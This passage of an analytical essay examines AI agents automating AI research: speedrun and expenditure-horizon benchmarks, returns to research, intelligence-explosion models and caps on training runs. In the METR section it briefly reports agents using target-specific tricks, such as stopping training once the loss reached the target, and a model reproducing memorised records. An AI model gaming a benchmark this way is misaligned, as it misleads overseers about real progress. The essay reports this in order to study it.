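| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |

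GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read people's submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The August run was much shorter, which explains some of the difference, but much of the May result probably came from combining methods that people had published.

Fable 5 did far better without that help. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week, so its progress slowed but didn't stop. In total, it cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.21 relative to the baseline. Amodei would call a single gain of that size small, and Fable 5 reached it by combining many smaller gains.

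Prime Intellect found that most models proposed similar ideas and differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models tested an idea once and dropped it, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and came back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by returning to an optimiser setting it had already tried.

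Good experimental habits also helped the agents deal with overlapping gains. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. In the May experiment, by contrast, the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. Thorough pruning then improved Claude's solution by about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse.

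The ranking of models is less certain than the table suggests, because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the table shows results from favourable runs rather than averages. Prime Intellect also cites a test with weaker results by Intology, the developer of Locus, in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress.

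### What agents achieve for a given sum

METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026 to compare agents and people on cost. It is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. If A(x) is the percentage speedup that an agent achieves with x dollars, and people pay $2,500 for each 1 percent, the horizon is the value of x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500

Agents are a better buy than people only below that budget. The definition assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent's curve stayed above the human line at every budget, there would be no horizon, because the agent would always be the better buy.

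METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78 of the main speedrun, which then took about 86 seconds. The budget covered the cost of running the model and its experiments on 32 H100s. Repeated tests showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky runs. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

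Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. At $10,000 each, that is $6,700 to $10,000 per 1 percent speedup, well above METR's estimate for people. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to the chips and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most budgets. But it doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speedup much.

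The horizon itself depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. Dividing each horizon by that cost gives the agent's speedup at the point where the two are equal:

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Its speedup there | GPT-5.5's horizon | Its speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

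GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the roughly $7,000 it spent after the first $2,300. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same kind finds those branches bare. Running the agent twice therefore doesn't double the improvement.

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best agents' work. He would have accepted roughly 70 percent of their ideas, which accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The ideas he liked best included GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, worth about 0.4 percent, and Opus 4.8's shorter and rebalanced training schedule, worth 0.6 to 0.8 percent. He rejected tricks that depended on the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached it.

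Many of the rest were adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. Gains from adjusting settings are the least likely to carry over to larger models, since the best settings often change with model size.

METR chose a recent record as the starting point because the models had memorized older ones. In earlier tests that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then reproduced later records. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after 78, so METR thinks the improvements they found there were genuine discoveries.

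These horizons are probably already out of date. The strongest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On the optimiser track, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 and ten times as much as GPT-5.5. METR's method also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

### The absence of a large innovation

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in its 153 runs. The winning ideas all resembled published ones, and the company was surprised by how little novelty it saw. The AI agents that improved SAT solvers also mostly recombined human ideas and added small optimisations.

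People rarely produce large innovations on these tasks either. Muon is the best-known example from the speedrun, and its speedup there was only 1.26x. The failure of the novelty-gated search is stronger evidence than the four speedrun records, because its agents were looking specifically for new ideas. But the search used models from spring 2026, and nobody has published a comparable test with newer ones.

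The tasks make large innovations hard to find. Autoresearch keeps a change only if it lowers the loss of a small model within five minutes. An agent following this rule would probably have thrown away sparse attention, which did badly in Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model. Testing each idea at several scales would help, but the speedrun and autoresearch don't reward agents for that.

Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas reflects the limits of the models or of the speedrun, and both are plausible. The agents' failure to invent an optimiser comparable to Muon is evidence of the models' limits, because people invented Muon in the same contest. Their failure to invent something like the transformer is very weak evidence of this.

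### From small tasks to a whole company

A large gain on a small task may hardly affect a company's overall progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, made one of the low-level calculations used to train Gemini 23 percent faster. The company reports that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. If a 1.23x speedup saved 1 percent overall, the calculation took up about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that any further speedup could have saved.

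One percent of a frontier training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would be 5×10^24 FLOP, more than three times what Barnett estimates for all 36 published innovations he studied. But as a compute-equivalent gain, it is only about 1.01x.

Work on low-level code also has a natural limit, as Byrnes argued. Recursive tested its system on 235 calculations, where a score of 1 is the estimated best the hardware can do. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, which closes 18 percent of the gap to 1.

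Anthropic has its models speed up the code for training a small language model, and reports that the speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's automated test of AI research runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. A 52x speedup is possible only if the original code is far from optimal. By comparison, Opus 4.8 improved the heavily optimised speedrun by just 1.5 percent.

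In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Both results are self-reported, but a company has less reason to exaggerate the second.

Other company figures lie between these extremes. METR notes that Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about 4x, and that the company credited the model with an 8x increase in lines of code merged. Only 4 of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the tools around it. METR urges caution with all such estimates, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress.

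A 4x gain in productivity may not double the rate of progress. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on labour, roughly what OpenAI's 2024 accounts imply, quadrupling effective labour multiplies research effort by only 4^0.4, or about 1.7. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, or saved time mostly on work that wasn't delaying their research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) point out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the research process, including choosing which ideas to pursue. They want companies to track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much money goes to labour versus computation. These figures would help show whether AI is replacing research labour inside a company or just producing more code.

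Kirgis and colleagues tested more of that process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with no score to optimise. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to satisfy about their own questions. But a company running thousands of agents on work like this would need someone to judge every result, whereas the speedrun scores results automatically.

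## What each answer implies for progress driven by cheap AI labour

AI agents can find small gains on short, automatically scored tasks, and companies could soon run far more of them. How much this would speed up overall progress depends on what share of progress comes from gains that agents can find this way, and on what happens to the rest of progress if training runs stop growing.

### An illustration

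Suppose a share s of algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, comes from gains that AI workers can find on benchmark-sized tasks, and they find them k times faster than people do now. Set today's rate of progress at 1. If training computation keeps growing, the rest of progress continues as before and the total rate is

(1 − s) + sk

Suppose also that the rest comes entirely from growth in training computation. If that growth stops, only sk remains. With k = 10, and taking today's gain as 3x a year, this gives:

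| Share s | Rate, computation growing | Gain per year | Rate, computation fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.1 | about 10x | 1.2 | 3.7x |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | about 1,100x | 6 | about 730x |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. They imply gains of several hundredfold a year, which suggests that k couldn't stay at 10 for long.

If progress comes from many small gains, s is high. A value of 0.6 is close to the 58 percent share of small gains in one mixture consistent with Amodei's description. Cheap labour would then speed up progress about sixfold, and freezing the size of training runs would make little difference.

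If a few large innovations account for most progress, s could be as low as 0.12, the log share of "everything else" in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Cheap labour would still double the rate of progress while computation grew. If computation stopped growing, the rate would be only slightly above today's, because the extra labour would mostly make up for the lost growth in computation. Without AI workers, stopping that growth would cut the rate to 0.12 times today's.

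If progress comes mostly from better data, s depends on the kind of data. Ryan Greenblatt notes that many past improvements in training datasets look like work that automated researchers could do by testing. If so, s would be near 0.6 or higher, and the work could continue even if computation stayed fixed. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that AI might sustain an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

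Filtering suits this kind of testing better than writing expert answers does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that data will become harder to improve once it is as good as the best human work. Until then, developers can remove bad text or pay experts to write down what they know. After that, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each one. When they invented a replacement for transformers, they would also lack similar material to the millions of tutorials and programs from which they learned about transformers.

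Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion by no more than about a factor of two. It argues that they would make each step harder by roughly the same factor, so progress could still accelerate. But nobody has tested whether that factor would stay constant as AI systems moved further beyond human data.

### Why the speedup would shrink

If experiments are scarce, ten times as much labour gives a k below 10. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on labour, k is about 2.5, and reaching 10 takes more than 300 times as much labour. With k at 2.5 and training computation fixed, the total rate is 1.5 if s is 0.6, and 0.3 if s is 0.12.

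Agents may also run out of gains they can find, which is the idea behind Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Suppose people would need two years to find all the gains that the agents can find. Agents working ten times faster would find them in about ten weeks, so k would average only 2 over the first year. To raise k again, the company would need agents that could find harder gains, or new ideas that created more easy ones.

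Even without a fixed supply, later gains usually take more work. A common assumption is that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by the same factor. On that assumption, a lasting speedup requires effort to keep growing. Suppose cumulative effort now triples every year, and AI labour suddenly makes yearly effort ten times larger, after which yearly effort stays constant. Progress would be ten times faster at first, five times faster after about five weeks, and back to today's rate after about ten months.

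Cunningham and colleagues describe another way that progress could speed up briefly and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes training 1.8 times more efficient overall, and further improvements to it can never make training more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures.

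### If small experiments can find large innovations

The low value of s depends on the assumption that AI workers can't find large innovations. But people found the transformer with a modest amount of computation, and an automated system could test each new idea at several model sizes and score it by how its advantage changes with size.

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a little under 40 percent of the log gain came from the growth of the transformer's advantage. If AI workers could make the remaining gains ten times faster, including those from large innovations, s would rise from 0.12 to about 0.62. The total rate would then be 6.6 with computation growing and 6.2 with it fixed, almost the same as if progress came mostly from small gains.

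The disagreement about the size of past gains therefore matters less than whether cheap experiments can lead to the next large gain. An average rate is also a poor guide to when rare discoveries will happen. If people find one large innovation every ten years and AI workers find one a year on average, more than a third of years would still bring none. So far, agents working on benchmark-sized tasks haven't found a large innovation.

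### Returns to research and the threshold of 1

AI labour could keep growing without more hardware if more efficient software let a company run more AI workers on the same chips. Whether this produces a software intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles, or capability improves by an equivalent amount, each time cumulative research effort doubles.

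Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last.

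If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting faster. In the model, progress becomes infinite after eight months, although physical limits would stop it in practice. The general rule is that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
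| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.7 | 1.35x |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.4 | 0.82x |
| 3 | 0.63x |

An explosion therefore requires r above 1. If r is below 1, progress eventually slows, but it could be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Forethought takes estimates of r from several fields, with central values of 0.8 for chess engines, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Many small gains aren't enough for an explosion if each one takes more and more work. Stockfish's developers found small gains for years, yet the estimate for chess engines is below 1.

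For AI software as a whole, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that estimates of training efficiency miss. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers couldn't expand their experiments if hardware stayed fixed. It still considers an explosion plausible, since AI workers could design better experiments and work on methods that need less computation.

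Training time is another obstacle, because a frontier run can take months. Forethought responds that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30x, the company could cut the next run to a third of the length and use the remaining 10x to train a better model.

### How scale dependence changes the forecast

Ho argues that these models overstate the effect of research effort. They treat software progress as the result of research, sometimes with computation for experiments as a second input, but leave out the growth of training runs. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old innovations, researchers achieved less than the estimates imply.

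If only a share s of progress continues with training computation fixed, the measured r has to be multiplied by s, and an explosion requires the result to exceed 1. With a measured r of 1.4, s would have to exceed 0.71. With a measured r of 4, the top of Forethought's first range, an s of 0.6 gives a corrected r of 2.4 and an s of 0.12 gives 0.48. A low s rules out an explosion even on generous assumptions, unless AI workers can also find large innovations.

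Forethought accepts much of this argument. It wrote in a 2026 article on data that if progress at fixed training computation were half as fast, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Its own figures for 10^18 FLOP imply roughly that slowdown, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7.

Ho also thinks earlier estimates of r are too low in one respect, because they assume software progress of 3x a year, while his best guess is 10x. He says correcting this would raise r several-fold, but with the same growth in research effort, r would only about double, since ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before, and he puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15 percent. AI researchers could escape the bottleneck by finding new methods that scale very well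 or a great many small gains, but he suspects both are hard to find, because otherwise people would already have found them.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms explain why the same evidence could also make an explosion more likely. They describe possible improvements as a series of pools, each opening only when training runs reach a certain size. Researchers with training runs of 10^18 FLOP can search only the pools open at that scale. If an explosion began when runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, AI workers could search pools that nobody can reach today, and these might hold much more than the earlier ones.

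On this view, more computation also makes improvements easier to notice. An innovation that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain in a much larger run, where even a careless test would reveal it. Forethought suggests that larger scales probably offer more room for improvement, partly because human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains, yet humans can do much that other primates can't.

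The case for lowering the forecast is stronger because it rests on measured differences between architectures, while nobody knows what the unopened pools contain, and they could hold less than the earlier ones. Greater uncertainty raises the estimated chance of an explosion only if the best guess for r is below 1. Once computation stops growing, no new pools open, so AI workers would gradually exhaust those already open.

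### The current strength of the feedback loop

The threshold for r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do part of it. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves with more research effort, which they set at 1 because both have grown about threefold a year
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable
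- how much more capable models become when algorithms are more efficient, which they set at 6.5

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the product must exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which gives a product of about 0.6. They say the effect appears to be growing.

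The required productivity gain depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. At Ho's 10x a year instead of 3x, with nothing else changed, it would fall to about 7 percent, and the current 9 percent would be enough. At 1.5x a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues' work on small runs, it would rise to about 42 percent. Scale dependence would also make the 6.5 figure less reliable, because its calculation relies on the assumption that better algorithms and more computation have the same effect on capability.

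Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean lower returns and a higher threshold.

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

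Newer evidence suggests AI is already speeding up progress. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

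If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, it raised the rate to about 1.8x. In the illustration where computation grows, k must then be about 7.7 if s is 0.12, but only 2.3 if s is 0.6. The second combination seems easier to reconcile with what agents have achieved, but this is weak evidence for a high s, because the study measured performance on tasks, not training efficiency. Critics also point out that Anthropic's spending on computation has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. A doubling that depends on more chips is not evidence that the loop could sustain itself without them.

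Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve quickly at finding better algorithms while remaining short of data for other kinds of work, so the rest of the economy would benefit much less.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the computation in any one training run. A draft international agreement discussed in Forethought's notes would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters expect the computation needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year, which would weaken the cap over time. They therefore propose banning some AI research as well, although they call such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea".

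How quickly the cap would weaken depends on how much progress continues without larger runs. Using the same illustration and 3x a year as today's rate, the best model that developers could train under the cap would improve as if the limit had risen by these factors:

| Share s | Five years at today's pace of research | One year with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.9x | 3.7x |
| 0.6 | 27x | about 730x |

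If most gains are small and work at any scale, a cap would become much less effective within a few years, or within months if AI labour became abundant. Diminishing returns would probably keep the increase well below 730x, but regulators would still have to lower the cap repeatedly or also restrict research.

A cap would be much more effective if progress came from a few innovations whose benefit grows with computation, because it would also stop that benefit from growing. Forethought concludes that a ban on research would then be less necessary. The main risk is that somebody finds another innovation that works well even below the cap. A limit on the size of each run wouldn't prevent this, since a company could still run as many small experiments as its chips allowed.

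If progress comes mostly from data, a cap would leave developers free to filter text, buy expert answers and build practice environments. Many more developers could also approach the level of the best developer by distilling large models built before the cap took effect. In this case, rules on access to large models' output would matter more than the exact size of the cap.

The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought says the *AI 2040* proposal would do this, with runs growing from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Scale dependence makes that plan harder, because larger runs make new improvements available and good ideas more obvious. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a bad version of it might now beat the LSTM by 100x, so somebody would probably notice.

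Regulators can't tell how well a cap on training computation is working from the size of training runs alone. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. It also suggests that they agree not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent pace, without extra safeguards. To show whether a cap still worked, those measurements would have to isolate progress at a fixed amount of training computation, which most published estimates don't do.
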